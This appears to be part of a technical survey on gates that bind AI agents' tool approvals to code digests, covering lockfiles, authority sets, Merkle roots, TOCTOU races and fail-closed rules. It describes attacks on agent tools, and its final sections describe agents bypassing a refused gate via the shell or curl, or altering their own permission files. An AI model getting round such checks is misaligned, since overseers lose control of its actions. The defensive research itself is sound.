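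Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, bind the code more directly. They describe a harness for coding agents that creates a certificate for each Python tool when somebody registers it. The certificate records:

- a digest of the function's bytecode, the compiled instructions that Python runs
- a digest of its source code in a normalized form
- a digest of its dependencies
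- the permitted import path, environment variables and categories of side effect
- an authentication code from the publisher

On every call, before it interprets the arguments, the harness recomputes the digests and stops if one differs. It does this only when an operator has attached a registry of certified tools.

ETDI and the tool certificates would detect different changes. A new description would change an ETDI definition, but a tool certificate might remain valid because it has no field for the description that the model receives. New code would normally invalidate the certificate but might not change the ETDI definition. A grant can include digests of both. ETDI can also protect the definitions of remote tools, because the client needs no access to the code.

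The certificate's authentication code is an HMAC, which uses one secret key for both creating and checking the code. The harness must therefore hold the same key as the publisher, and anyone who steals it from the harness can forge certificates. A public-key signature, as in ETDI, avoids this.

Hegelich and colleagues keep the permission in a separate token, which specifies the permitted tools, paths, programs, network targets, number of calls and lifetime. If that token identifies a tool only by name, somebody could register new code under the old name with a new certificate, and existing tokens would cover it. Including the digest itself in the permission prevents this.

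The evidence for the certificates is thin. Hegelich and colleagues tested their harness on 252 prepared cases and measured a median decision time of 31.5 microseconds, but they don't report separate results for the certificates. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how many replaced tools the certificates would catch or how long the repeated hashing takes.

### Canonical form

A program has to turn a record into bytes before hashing it, and it can often do so in more than one way. These two JSON records have the same meaning but different digests:

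```
{"operation": "read", "calendar": "work"}
{"calendar": "work", "operation": "read"}
```

A canonical form is a rule that gives every record exactly one sequence of bytes. Without one, a harmless reordering of the fields would look like tampering. Zhou's implementation sorts the tools and encodes them in CBOR, a compact binary format.

The rule must also produce different bytes for different records. If a program joins each tool's name to its version number, a tool called `cal` at version `11.2` and a tool called `cal1` at version `1.2` both become `cal11.2`. They would then have the same digest even though SHA-256 worked correctly. Recording the length of each field prevents this.

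Code presents a harder version of the same problem, because a program may hash only part of what determines its behavior. The bytecode digest that Hegelich and colleagues use covers `co_code`, the part of a Python function that contains its instructions. Consider this function:

```python
def upload(events):
    post("https://api.calendar.example", events)
```

Python stores the address in a separate list of constants, and `co_code` contains only its position in that list. If an attacker replaces the address, `co_code` and its digest stay the same. Python also stores function names in a separate list, so a function that calls `os.stat(path)` to look up a file's details can have the same `co_code` as one that calls `os.remove(path)` to delete the file.

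The additional source digest may close this gap. Hegelich and colleagues compute it from the abstract syntax tree, a structured representation of the source code that includes constants and names. But they normalize the tree first and do not specify what this removes. Removing comments and line numbers would be harmless. If normalization also replaced all names and constants with placeholders, as some tools that search for duplicated code do, changing the address would again leave the digest unchanged.

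Even a complete source digest might not describe the code that runs. Python usually saves compiled code in a cache file and, by default, reuses it as long as the source file's size and modification time match those recorded in the cache. An attacker could change the address in the cache file and leave the source alone. The tool would then send the events to a different server, although the source digest and the instructions in `co_code` would be unchanged. The dependency digest might detect the change if it covers cache files, but Hegelich and colleagues also do not specify whether it does.

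It is safer to hash the exact bytes of the files that the interpreter will load, without normalizing them, so that nobody has to decide in advance which differences are harmless. The gate will then refuse a tool even if only its formatting has changed, and somebody will have to approve it again. Bytecode digests can also require a new approval when the source is unchanged, since a new version of Python may compile it into different instructions.

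### Permissions that limit the call but not the code

Several recent systems define the operations and limits of a grant much more precisely than an ordinary approval prompt does. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe one that checks every MCP call against a written policy. Their sample policy for a banking agent permits a transfer only under these conditions:

- The agent declares that it is paying a bill or sending a payment.
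- Its trust score, which falls after suspicious behavior, is at least 0.8.
- It already holds permission to read the account balance.
- The recipient appears in trusted material, such as the user's instruction, and not only in text that the agent has retrieved.

If the request passes, a policy engine issues a signed token that lasts 30 seconds and permits one call. A gateway verifies the token again just before forwarding the call. An agent may delegate its token to another agent in the same session, but only for the same action and resource, and never with a longer lifetime or more calls.

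Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the content that agents read. Across 949 attacked tasks, AgentCap reduced the attacks' success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4, and the agents completed about as many of the users' tasks as before. On another benchmark, InjecAgent, however, it lowered the completion rate under attack from 74.1% to 62.2% with GPT-4o. Each result comes from a single run, with policies that the researchers wrote for the benchmark, but the results are still good evidence that precise limits on calls can stop many attacks that use planted text.

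But no field of the token contains a digest of the tool's code, so a new version of the payment server could ignore the approved recipient and pay its publisher instead. The token's 30-second lifetime doesn't prevent this, because the policy engine will issue a new token for the next call without examining the code. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao designed AgentCap to defend against hostile content and messages, not replaced tools.

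CapScope has the same gap, although it is strict about who receives a permission. Before the agent reads any file, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need, given only the user's request and the project's file names. The harness turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions and gives each sub-agent part of what the limit allows. For example, a sub-agent that runs tests might be unable to edit source code.

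This division explains much of the difference between CapScope and the best other scheme that Bouras and colleagues tested. That scheme also set limits for each task but gave every sub-agent the same permissions, and the planted action occurred in 33 of 75 runs, compared with 3 under CapScope. CapScope was slower, averaging 316 seconds per run compared with 194. In two of its seven failed repairs, the initial prediction had left out a permission that the repair needed.

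CapScope compares a command word by word with a list of permitted commands. Permission for `pytest` covers `pytest tests/` but not a second command attached with a semicolon. However, CapScope does not check which program is installed under the name `pytest`.

Either system could add the missing comparison. AgentCap's policy engine could put the approved digest in the signed token, and the gateway could check it against the server's code before forwarding the call, if it can read that code. CapScope could record the digest of the `pytest` program, but that alone would not be enough, because the project code that `pytest` imports can change while `pytest` stays the same.

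## Which files the digest must cover

Many approved files, like `pytest`, depend on files that nobody approved. A deployment script reads a settings file, a Python tool loads dozens of packages, and a skill refers the agent to other documents. If a grant contains only the approved file's digest, somebody can change the outcome of a run by editing a file it depends on, and the digest will still match.

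### The authority set

Hossen examines this problem in code repositories. Many projects have workflows, files that list the commands an automation service should run, for example to deploy a program. Hossen calls the file that a person reviews the entrypoint, and the other files it leads to delegated files. Together they make up the authority set, every repository file that the run, as configured, will read. If a workflow calls a script and the script loads a settings file, all three belong to the set.

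Let *A*(*R*, *t*) be the authority set of a task *t* when the repository is in state *R*, and let *S* be the set of files whose contents the approval's digest covers. Hossen defines two properties:

- The approval is sound if *S* contains every file in *A*(*R*, *t*).
- The approval is exact if *S* = *A*(*R*, *t*).

If an approval is sound, the gate detects any change to a file that the run reads. If the approval is exact, the gate also ignores all other changes. A file missing from *S* therefore creates a security hole, while an unnecessary file in *S* only causes extra approval prompts.

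Some tools, such as Terraform, which creates cloud resources from text files, load every file in a directory. An attacker could change what such a tool does by adding a file, without touching the existing ones. A sound approval for these tools must therefore cover the directory's list of file names as well as the files' contents.

To get one digest for the whole set, Hossen hashes each file and then hashes the list of results:

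```
records = []
for each path in the authority set, in sorted order:
    add to records:  path + "\0" + SHA256(contents of the file)
set digest = SHA256(all records, joined by line breaks)
```

Sorting the paths and ending each with a zero byte (`\0`) puts the list into a canonical form. Renaming a file changes the digest because the paths are part of the input.

Hossen tested this on a small gate with three files. The workflow `deploy.yml` runs `scripts/deploy.py`, which reads the permissions to deploy from `policy.json`. After approval, Hossen edited only `policy.json`, adding admin rights.

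| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Digest of `deploy.yml` | `30c709dd` | `30c709dd` |
| Check of `deploy.yml` alone | Accepts | Accepts |
| Permissions deployed after that check | read | read, admin |
| Digest of all three files | `843072bb` | `e250cbcf` |
| Check of all three files | Accepts | Refuses |

The single-file check was accurate, since nobody had changed the approved workflow. It just didn't cover the file that determined the permissions.

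Two further demonstrations used copies of public repositories. In one, an addition to a Terraform file gave a cloud account role write access to a storage bucket that it could previously only read. In the other, a one-line edit lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The single-file check accepted both edits, and the set check rejected both. To make either edit, an attacker would have needed only an ordinary contributor's access to the file.

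### Single files, sets, manifests and commits

A grant can also refer to the files indirectly, through a manifest or a commit. A manifest is a file that lists other files with their digests, so the grant only has to contain the manifest's digest. A commit is a recorded snapshot of the whole repository.

| What the grant binds | When it is sound | Which irrelevant changes end the approval |
|---|---|---|
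| One file | Only if the run reads no other repository file | None |
| A set of files and directories | If the set includes everything that the run reads | Changes to files in the set that the run does not read |
| A manifest | If it lists everything that the run reads and the gate verifies every digest in it | Changes to listed files that the run does not read |
| A commit | Always, provided that the run uses exactly that snapshot | Any later commit |

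Binding an approval to a commit is the easiest way to make it sound, because nobody has to work out which files matter. In *Loop Engineering* (2026), a paper on coordinating coding agents, each approval includes the hash of one version and can be used only once. A new commit makes the approval invalid, even if the branch and the proposed change keep their names. Hossen recommends this method for any run that can be fixed to a commit.

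A standing approval has to remain valid through later commits, most of which may be unrelated to the approved task, so it needs a set or a manifest. Most existing Git repositories also use SHA-1 for commit identifiers. Git now uses a variant that detects the known collision attacks, but a SHA-256 digest of the files is safer.

None of the four covers anything outside the repository, such as packages from a public registry or the machine that runs the workflow.

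### How often the delegated files change

To find out whether single-file checks miss many changes in practice, Hossen collected 20 cases from 20 public repositories. Each case was a file that somebody might approve and the files it leads to. These authority sets contained 2 to 44 files, with a median of 5. Hossen then went through up to 500 commits per repository, 5,251 in total.

Of these commits, 542 changed at least one file in the authority set. In 296 of the 542 (54.6%), the entrypoint stayed the same, so a digest of the entrypoint alone would not have detected the change. All of these commits came from ordinary development.

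The percentage depends heavily on the sample. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. The share also varied by type of case, with the entrypoint staying the same in only 1 of 24 relevant commits where a program generates the workflow files, but in 145 of 184 where separate files determine what a release deploys. Hossen selected cases in which the entrypoint leads to other files, so the figure does not apply to approvals in general. Hossen also applied each repository's recent file set to its whole history, which may misclassify some older commits. Even so, the measurement is good evidence that developers often change the files behind an approved file without changing the approved file itself.

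A standing approval bound to the authority set would have required renewal at 542 commits, or about one in ten. An approval bound to the entrypoint would have required renewal at only 246 of these, but would have carried over to the other 296, which changed something else the run reads. How often renewal was needed differs between tasks. The policy cases needed it at 20 of 1,034 commits, while workflow steps defined in the same repository needed it at 131 of 277.

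### Who decides which files belong to the set

Someone has to list the files before the gate can hash them. A coding agent seems well suited to this, since it can read the repository and often already writes the description that the user approves. Hossen tested two agents, Codex CLI with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, on three multi-file tasks and one single-file task. Each agent had to write an approval record for each task. Hossen repeated every combination eight times with several record formats.

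When the record had room for only one file, the agents always entered the entrypoint. When it allowed a set, they produced 62 usable records, and Hossen compared these with hand-audited lists:

- 61 contained a correctly computed digest of the files that the agent had chosen.
- 59 covered every audited file.
- 24 covered the audited files and no others.

Most of the records with extra files covered whole directories, which is usually harmless. The number of exact records rises to 40 if the reference for one task includes the whole directory that its deployment tool opens.

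The Terraform task shows why 59 out of 62 is not good enough. Codex CLI chose the audited 43 files in all eight of its runs, but Claude Code chose four other sets in its eight runs. Two of Claude Code's records covered five workflow files and none of the 42 Terraform files, although the accompanying summaries mentioned Terraform. A gate that relied on either record would have accepted any change to the cloud resources being deployed.

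The remaining failure was less dangerous. An agent covered every file in the repository but wrote the paths in a nonstandard form, so a gate that recomputed the digest would have refused to run the task.

The agents could not reliably warn that a single file was insufficient, either. When Hossen allowed them to give this warning, they gave it in 44 of 48 runs on the tasks that needed several files, but also in 15 of 16 runs on the task that needed only one. Newer models may choose files more accurately, but a record with a missing file looks just like a complete one, and its digest can still be correct.

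Hossen concludes that the gate should compute the digest itself and take the list of files from a source it can verify. Terraform, for example, can save a plan that includes the configuration it was computed from, and applying that plan performs the planned operations. A repository can also declare the files in a manifest, provided that the approval covers the manifest too. Otherwise an attacker could remove a file from the manifest and then change that file. Where neither a saved plan nor a manifest is available, the gate can cover whole directories, but these must be chosen carefully because two of the three tasks with several files had one audited file outside the main directories. Comparing the gate's list with the agent's own is still useful, since a difference may reveal an omission.

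People also find this hard. Hossen audited 30 candidate sets and left only 8 unchanged. Another 12 needed corrections, and Hossen excluded the other 10, including 7 that the audit could not complete.

The agent program's own configuration is easy to forget. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, points out that skills, tool servers, imported settings and hooks (which run at fixed points in a session) are files that can name programs or allow tools. Any such files that are in the project and affect an approved run belong to that run's authority set.

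### Packages that change under a fixed version

Most tools also load packages that are not in the project's repository. An MCP server written in Python or JavaScript typically has a few direct dependencies, which have their own dependencies. The server's publisher usually specifies a range of acceptable versions for each package, and an installer picks a version within that range. Two installations of the same server can therefore contain different code.

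The security company Corelight observed this in its laboratory, as Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* reported in November 2026. An administrator's workstation ran one fixed release of an MCP server. Over five weeks, with no change to its configuration, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed versions, including a cryptography library and the MCP software development kit.

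The AI assistants on the workstation started their servers with `uvx`, a program that downloads a Python package and runs it. For one community server, the project had published a list of exact package versions with their digests, but `uvx` ignored it and used the looser version ranges. Most starts reused a stored installation, but whenever `uvx` built a new one, it chose the packages again from the public index. A hijacked package may be online for only minutes or hours, but an installation built in that time could include it. The servers had access to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

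A digest of the configuration would have stayed the same throughout. So would a digest of the server's own package, because the changes were all in other packages.

Corelight then examined 35 MCP servers from its laboratory and two vendors' catalogs. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch dependencies from a public registry, either at every start or whenever somebody installed the server or built an image of it. The sample was not random, and Corelight sells security products, but the mechanism is well understood and the observation is specific.

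*ProbeID* (2026), a paper on checking the identity of MCP tools, reports a similar problem. The researchers had to reinstall four servers from npm. They used the versions they had recorded, but three tools then behaved differently. Newer dependencies are a plausible cause, though a changed setting could have had the same effect.

Many projects do not even fix the version of the server. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,660 public GitHub repositories containing configurations for coding agents. It found an MCP package without a fixed version in 260 of them, which is 9.8% of the total and 24.5% of the 1,063 that configured any MCP server. A typical entry used `npx`, the JavaScript equivalent of `uvx`, followed by a package name and no version number.

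The repositories came from searches for projects that advertise agent tools, so the figures may not apply to private or less prominent ones. Kapner and colleagues also examined the configurations rather than the code that ran, and a computer may keep using a stored copy of a package even when the configuration would allow a newer one. But the remaining repositories are not necessarily safe, because fixing the server's version does not fix the versions of its dependencies.

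Security software may not find these servers. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) notes that servers started through `npx` never appear in a project's dependency file, where scanners look for packages. Applications usually list their MCP servers in some file, but *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that the file has no standard name. A gate can avoid this problem by working from the command it is about to run.

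### Lockfiles

A lockfile records the exact version, and often the digest, of every package that an installer selected. It is a manifest in Hossen's sense, so a grant can cover many packages by including the lockfile's digest. The gate must also check that the installed packages match the lockfile, because if the launcher ignores the lockfile, as `uvx` did, an unchanged lockfile doesn't show that the code is unchanged.

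Lockfiles differ in what they cover. According to *KEVGraph* (2026), npm lockfiles and those of Poetry, a Python package manager, include indirect dependencies, while Maven, a widely used build tool for Java, has no standard lockfile. For MCP servers, mcpguards' *mcp lock* records the version and digest of each server's npm package. This detects a replaced server but can miss changes to its dependencies, because an npm package normally does not contain them. The tool marks servers from the Python index as impossible to lock.

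A publisher's lockfile also may not control what users of the package install. This is the case for libraries in Composer, the PHP package manager, according to *Yesterday's Code, Today's Dependencies* (2026). Of the PHP releases with dependency lists that the paper examined, 82.9% had no lockfile. Publishers often leave it out on purpose. For example, the documentation of the networking software Crossbar.io, in *Reproducible Builds with uv.lock*, explains that the application has a lockfile but its libraries do not, because libraries should remain compatible with a changing set of other packages. The person who approves a tool may therefore have to create the lockfile.

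Package managers can also rewrite lockfiles. *Implicit, Yet Impactful* (2026), a study of Java dependencies, notes that they typically do so automatically when a developer changes a direct dependency and locks the project again. Indirect dependencies may then move to new versions that nobody chose. If the grant includes the lockfile's digest, the gate will not run the tool until somebody approves the new lockfile.

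Corelight's second test suggests that this approach works. The company froze five servers by fixing each one to a commit, installing it once from a lockfile with digests, turning off update checks and launching the installed copy directly. Over the next two weeks the servers started 457 times, and the list of installed packages always matched the list from the day of installation. Comparing all the files would have given stronger evidence, since somebody could edit an installed package without changing the list. The test does show that the drift stops when the launcher no longer chooses packages. However, freezing a server also stops security fixes from arriving automatically.

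### Merkle roots

An artifact's dependency closure is the artifact plus everything it loads, directly or through other dependencies. *Versioned Transitive Dependency-Closure Binding and Operation-Time Effect Governance for Agent Skills* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example of why a grant should cover the whole closure. A user authorizes a skill called `invoice-pay` to make one payment. The skill uses a helper skill, `bank-wire`, and a package, `iban`. Later `bank-wire` changes from version 2.1 to 2.2, which replaces the recipient before submitting the payment. The files and signature of `invoice-pay` stay the same.

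A Merkle root is a digest that covers a whole closure. To compute it, a program hashes each component together with the roots of the components it depends on. Let *F*(*d*) be the contents of component *d* and *D*(*d*) its direct dependencies. The root *R*(*d*) is then

*R*(*d*) = *H*(*F*(*d*), {(*u*, *R*(*u*)) : *u* ∈ *D*(*d*)}).

*ProofPatch* (2026) uses this formula to tell when a human review of a mathematical statement is out of date, but the formula works equally well for tools. In the payment example, `bank-wire` and `iban` have no dependencies, so each one's root depends only on its own contents. The root of `invoice-pay` depends on its own contents and on both of those roots. The table uses invented, shortened digests to show what happens when `bank-wire` changes.

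| Component | Own files | Root before the update | Root after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iban` | Unchanged | `5c1e` | `5c1e` |
| `bank-wire` | Changed | `a730` | `0fd2` |
| `invoice-pay` | Unchanged | `e94b` | `6b18` |

If the grant contains the root `e94b`, the gate will block `invoice-pay` from running after the update. A separate grant for `iban` remains valid. *Assay* (2026) applies the same idea to claims about software and proves in general that a change to code makes every claim that depends on that code out of date but does not affect other claims.

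A single digest of all the files in the closure would detect the same update. But with a Merkle root, each component also has its own root, so the gate can follow the changed roots down to the component that changed and show the user what is different.

If two components depend on each other, the formula needs an adjustment because neither root can be computed first. ProofPatch treats such a group as one unit, as do Zhu and Wang. Zhu and Wang also hash each connection between components, including its type. This matters if a skill is supposed to call a package only through a helper that restricts it. A version that calls the package directly could have the same components, but it would have a different root because the connections are hashed too.

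### Skills and their dependencies

Zhu and Wang use such a root in ClosureBound, a design for a gate that controls skills. Its procedure for finding the closure starts with the skill and looks up the exact identity of everything the skill refers to. It then does the same for each of those items until it finds nothing new. If an item has no exact version or the evidence for its identity is missing, the procedure stops and the gate refuses the request. Otherwise the root goes into the grant.

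The gate repeats this search just before the operation takes effect and compares the new root with the one in the grant. Checking when the skill first loads would be too early, because agents usually open a skill's supporting files only when they need them, and a script may select a package only when it runs. If the roots differ, the user or an organization's policy has to issue a new grant, because ClosureBound never edits the old one.

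The difficult part is again finding all the files. Zhu and Wang examined 549 public skills, 530 from an OpenAI repository and 19 from Anthropic's. Of these, 526 had files besides the main document, but only 21 main documents named all of those files. In 67 skills, links led to files in the repository but outside the skill's own directory. None of the 549 had a field declaring its dependencies. These counts do not measure what agents load, since an agent may never use a named file and may need an unnamed one. But they show that hashing the main document is not enough, and that for some skills even hashing the whole directory may leave something out.

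Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on a much larger scale in *Skills Are Not Islands*. They built a program that infers dependencies from a skill's metadata, instructions and scripts, and ran it on 1.43 million skills. About 72% of the npm packages and 73% of the Python packages it found came in through other skills, so the original skill did not declare them. Names did little to distinguish the skills, since 59% shared a name with another.

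On a hand-labeled test set, the program scored 0.95 on F1, a measure that combines missed and false findings and has a maximum of 1. This is very good for a survey but not enough for a gate, because even one missed dependency could change without the gate detecting it. Jia and colleagues recommend that developers keep records similar to lockfiles, listing the version and source of everything a skill reuses, which would give a gate a definite list to check.

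The evidence for ClosureBound itself is limited. Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 40 invented cases, 32 of them unsafe. A check of the skill's own identity let 26 of the unsafe cases through, and a check of the full closure at loading time let 20 through. ClosureBound stopped all 32 and handled the eight harmless cases correctly. However, Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the prototype, and some of the cases involve a changed payment or an expired grant instead of changed code. They warn against reading the results as detection rates. The prototype did not work with real package managers or MCP servers, so the test supports the logic of the design but doesn't show that it can find every dependency.

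### What the closure of files leaves out

A program can download code from an address it assembles while running, so reading its files beforehand does not reveal what it will execute. ClosureBound refuses skills that depend on downloaded code, like those in the skills.sh campaign, unless it can list the download in advance or enclose it in something with a fixed identity. A gate without that rule would accept such a skill without checking the download.

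Plugins cause a different problem, because the approved program may not refer to them. `pytest`, for example, automatically loads plugins from other installed packages. Anyone who can install a package in the same environment can therefore add code to a test run without changing `pytest`, the project or any file that either of them names. A grant can cover plugins by binding the complete list of installed packages and their contents.

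Environment variables can make a program load other code even if every approved file is unchanged. `PYTHONPATH` adds directories that Python searches before the installed packages, so Python may load a module from there instead of the approved one. `NODE_OPTIONS` can make Node.js load an extra file before the main program. The gate should set such variables instead of inheriting them, and it can include their values in the digest. Zhu and Wang do something similar for lockfiles, platforms and other settings that affect the choice of dependencies.

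A container image can cover much of this at once, since it includes the language interpreter, the system libraries and all installed packages. Zhu and Wang accept an image with a fixed digest in place of a complete list of its contents. Any change to the image then ends the approval, even if the tool doesn't use the part that changed. The digest also does not cover files or variables that the host adds when it starts the container, or code that the program downloads later.

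A developer can check for omissions by comparing the approved list with what a tool loads when it runs. Help Net Security's *Open-source MCP server monitoring for Python apps* (2026) describes a program from the security company BlueRock that records every Python module an MCP server loads, with its path and SHA-256 digest. Any module in this record that is missing from the grant's list is an omission. The record covers only the observed runs, so it may miss a module needed for a rare operation. The program also hashes the module's file on disk, which may differ from the cached version that Python executes. The open-source version only records modules and cannot block unapproved ones.

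## Enforcing the check when the code runs

A complete list of files protects the user only if the bytes the gate hashes are the bytes that run. They can differ because programs usually open a file by its path, and someone can replace the file at that path between one opening and the next.

### The gap between check and use

Programmers call this flaw a time-of-check-to-time-of-use race, or TOCTOU. For example, the gate might check the calendar tool and then start Python, which opens the tool's file a second time.

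| Time | Event | File at `calendar.py` |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The gate opens the file and computes its digest | Approved |
| 3 ms | The digest matches, so the gate allows the run | Approved |
| 5 ms | An attacker moves a harmful file to `calendar.py` | Harmful |
| 20 ms | Python opens `calendar.py` and runs it | Harmful |
| 60 ms | The attacker puts the original file back | Approved |

The gate computed the digest correctly, and anyone who inspects the file afterwards will find the approved version. The attacker only needs write access to the directory, and another of the agent's tools may well have it.

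Even a short gap between the check and the use is unsafe, because an attacker can keep trying. *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU* (2026) describes Chronos, a program that tests for this attack without relying on lucky timing. Chronos pauses the target just before the system call that uses the file, lets the attacker's change happen, and then checks which object the call acted on. A developer could test a gate the same way, by pausing Python just before it opens the file a second time while a script swaps the file.

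Code can also run before any check. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, discusses a flaw in Claude Code (CVE-2025-59536) that let versions before 1.0.111 run code from an untrusted project before the user accepted the trust dialog. Rashidi compares this to a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) race, although here the code ran before the check rather than between the check and the use.

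A gate for MCP tools can have the same flaw. A local server has to be running before it can list its tools, so its startup code runs before the model proposes any call. A gate that only checks calls is too late to block that code, so the server's files have to be checked before the gate launches the server.

### Running the bytes that were checked

The simplest remedy is to hash the files again before every call. This catches a file that somebody changed days or weeks after approval, but it doesn't prevent the swap in the timeline, because the gate and Python still open the file separately. Rehashing also adds reading time to every call, which matters mainly for large tools.

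Reusing the result of an earlier check saves time but makes the gap longer. *ACLE-MCP* (2026) tests this in a remote-tool design that issues short-lived permissions called leases. The complete design blocked all 190 attack samples it was meant to block. When the researchers removed the checks on how recent a result was, attacks that relied on a later change or an old result succeeded. For high-risk calls, *ACLE-MCP* recommends short reuse periods, cancellation whenever the server changes, or leases that work only once.

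A stronger remedy is to read the file once and run exactly what was read:

```
code = copy of the whole file in the gate's own memory
if SHA256(code) differs from grant.digest:    refuse
run code, without opening the path again
```

The gate needs the copy because keeping the original file open only stops an attacker from substituting another file by renaming it. The attacker may still be able to overwrite the open file's contents. On Linux, the gate can put the copy in a memory-only file and seal it against writing before computing the digest.

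This uses some memory and works well for a single-file program. But most tools import other modules, which Python still looks up by path. Some tools also look for data files next to their code and fail when they run from memory.

The strongest of the three remedies is to run the tool from a read-only snapshot. When the user approves the tool, the gate copies it and its dependencies into a new directory, makes the directory read-only for the agent and its tools, and then hashes the copy and names the directory after the digest. To run the tool later, the gate takes the digest from the grant and runs the copy in the directory with that name. Updates go into a different directory, so they don't change the approved copy.

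The gate must hash the snapshot, not the original files, or an attacker could change the files between hashing and copying. Snapshots take up disk space, and a tool that writes logs or caches beside its code needs a separate place for them. But as long as nobody can write to the snapshot, the gate doesn't have to rehash everything before each call.

Linux can enforce this for individual files with fs-verity, which makes a file read-only and checks each block against a Merkle tree when a program reads it. The grant has to record the fs-verity digest, which differs from the file's ordinary SHA-256 digest. Container images with a fixed digest offer weaker protection after installation, because container software generally verifies an image when downloading it rather than every time it starts one. An administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, can therefore alter the unpacked files.

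None of these remedies covers code that a tool downloads while it runs. In an example from Shen and colleagues, an MCP server loads its core functions from an outside content delivery network.

### Servers that keep running

According to *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026), agent programs usually start a local MCP server once and keep it alive for the whole session. The running code is in memory, but the gate hashes files on disk, so a check before each call can wrongly allow or wrongly block the call.

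If an update changes the files, the gate will refuse calls to a process that may still be running the approved code. The process may also import one of the changed files later and end up with a mixture of old and new code. The opposite error, allowing calls to a process that is running unapproved code, is worse. An attacker can install a harmful file, wait for the server to start, and then restore the approved file. Every later digest will match, although the harmful code is still running.

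To avoid both errors, the gate should start the server itself from verified bytes and send calls only to that process. It also needs to stop the process when the grant ends, since refusing new calls doesn't stop work already running in the background. Starting a new process for every call would be stricter, but it would add startup time to each call and lose anything the server keeps in memory, such as an open login session.

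### When a check fails or cannot finish

A gate needs a rule for every way a check can go wrong. The table compares a gate that fails closed with one that fails open.

| Condition | Fail closed | Fail open |
|---|---|---|
| The digest differs | Refuse until somebody approves the new code | Log a warning and run the new code |
| The grant contains no digest | Refuse | Rely on the tool's name |
| The gate cannot read the file | Refuse | Run the file unchecked |
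| A remote verifier does not answer | Refuse, unless a saved answer is still valid | Treat silence as approval |
| The grant has expired or the user has revoked it | Refuse and stop any running process | Let the current session continue |
| The outcome of a call is unknown | Record the call as possibly completed and do not repeat it | Assume that the call failed and repeat it |

For years, many web browsers used a security check that failed open. Websites prove their identity with certificates, and the authority that issued a certificate can revoke it, for example after a thief steals the site's private key. These browsers asked the authority's server whether a certificate was still valid, but if the server didn't answer, they usually accepted the certificate anyway, a policy called soft-fail.

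Browser makers chose this because the authorities' servers were sometimes down, and the login pages of hotel and airport networks often blocked access to them, so a strict rule would have made many legitimate sites unreachable. But an attacker who can use a stolen certificate against somebody usually controls part of that person's network connection and can block the check too, so it failed in the situation it was meant for. In 2012 Chrome stopped making these online checks for most certificates and began to receive a list of selected revocations from Google instead.

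A gate can use a similar list. It can compare digests without a network connection, so it needs outside updates only for revocations. If the gate stores a signed revocation list with an expiry date, an attacker who blocks updates can delay a revocation only until that date. After that, the gate refuses to run the tool. An attacker can therefore disable the tool by blocking updates, but can't use this method to run changed code.

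### Calls with an unknown outcome

The last row of the table differs from the others because the gate has already allowed the call. Suppose an agent orders office supplies for $400 and the connection drops before the supplier replies. The order may or may not have gone through, so the company may pay twice if the agent tries again.

Schrock (2026) proposes a procedure for such cases in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*. This is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Schrock submitted the seventh and current version as an individual on 9 September 2026. No IETF working group has adopted the draft, and it expires on 13 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

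Schrock's grant includes a budget, and a shared database keeps track of it:

remaining = total − consumed − reserved

With a total budget of $2,500, the supply order would go like this:

1. The database reserves $400, which leaves $2,100.
2. Just before the order goes out, the database checks the grant again and moves the $400 from reserved to consumed.
3. If the supplier confirms the order, the gate records it as executed. If the connection drops, the gate records the outcome as indeterminate, and the $400 remains consumed.

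The agent may not retry the order under a new number and must find out what happened to the original. The database returns the money to the budget only if there is proof that the order never went out. Some of the budget may therefore go unused, which Schrock considers safer than letting the agent spend the same money twice. The rule against blind retries is just as useful for emails and other actions that a gate cannot undo.

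### Keeping the gate and the grants out of reach

All of these checks depend on a gate and a set of grants that neither the agent nor its tools can alter. Joshi recommends storing permanent permissions in a file that the model cannot write to in any mode. To test this, Joshi suggests trying to write to the file in every mode, with every file tool and from a sandboxed shell. Every attempt should fail. Joshi's own harness passed, but nobody else checked the result.

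Protecting the file's path may not be enough, because sandbox rules often apply to paths and not to the files themselves. If a rule forbids writing to `.agent/grants.json`, a tool could still rename the `.agent` directory and create a new one with its own `grants.json`. Joshi therefore argues that the sandbox should also forbid creating, renaming or removing a protected path and the directories above it.

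The agent may also be able to change its permissions without touching the file. Joshi's examples include a scheduled prompt that runs a settings command, and a settings service that accepts the agent's credentials. Signed grants don't help if an attacker can replace the program that checks them or edit its configuration, as SANDWORM_MODE edited the configurations of AI assistants.

It is safer to run the gate under a separate operating-system account that owns both the grants and the gate's program files. The agent can then send requests to the gate but cannot change it. Schrock similarly allows only the service that enforces permissions to write to the permission database, and requires protection for backups. An old backup could otherwise bring back a grant that the user has revoked. Installation is more complicated with a separate account, and usually requires administrator rights.

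### Other routes to the same effect

Suppose the gate refuses to run a changed calendar tool, but the agent also has a shell. The model could propose `python calendar.py`, which runs the changed code without the gate's check. If the shell can read the user's login, the model could also use `curl`, a program for sending web requests, to delete events from the calendar directly.

This can happen without an attacker. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" encourages the model to look for a workaround, and recommends telling it who refused the action and that the action did not take place. Such a message may discourage another attempt but cannot prevent one.

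*Tool Selection Is Not Execution* (Das, 2026) applies the requirement to every route through which an agent could cause the same effect, such as MCP, a web request, a browser, a shell or a file. Each route must either apply the same check or be unable to cause the effect. This is also an individual Internet-Draft, from August 2026, and not a standard. Das intends it to be informational and notes that some of its concepts are the subject of pending patent applications, which could affect implementers.

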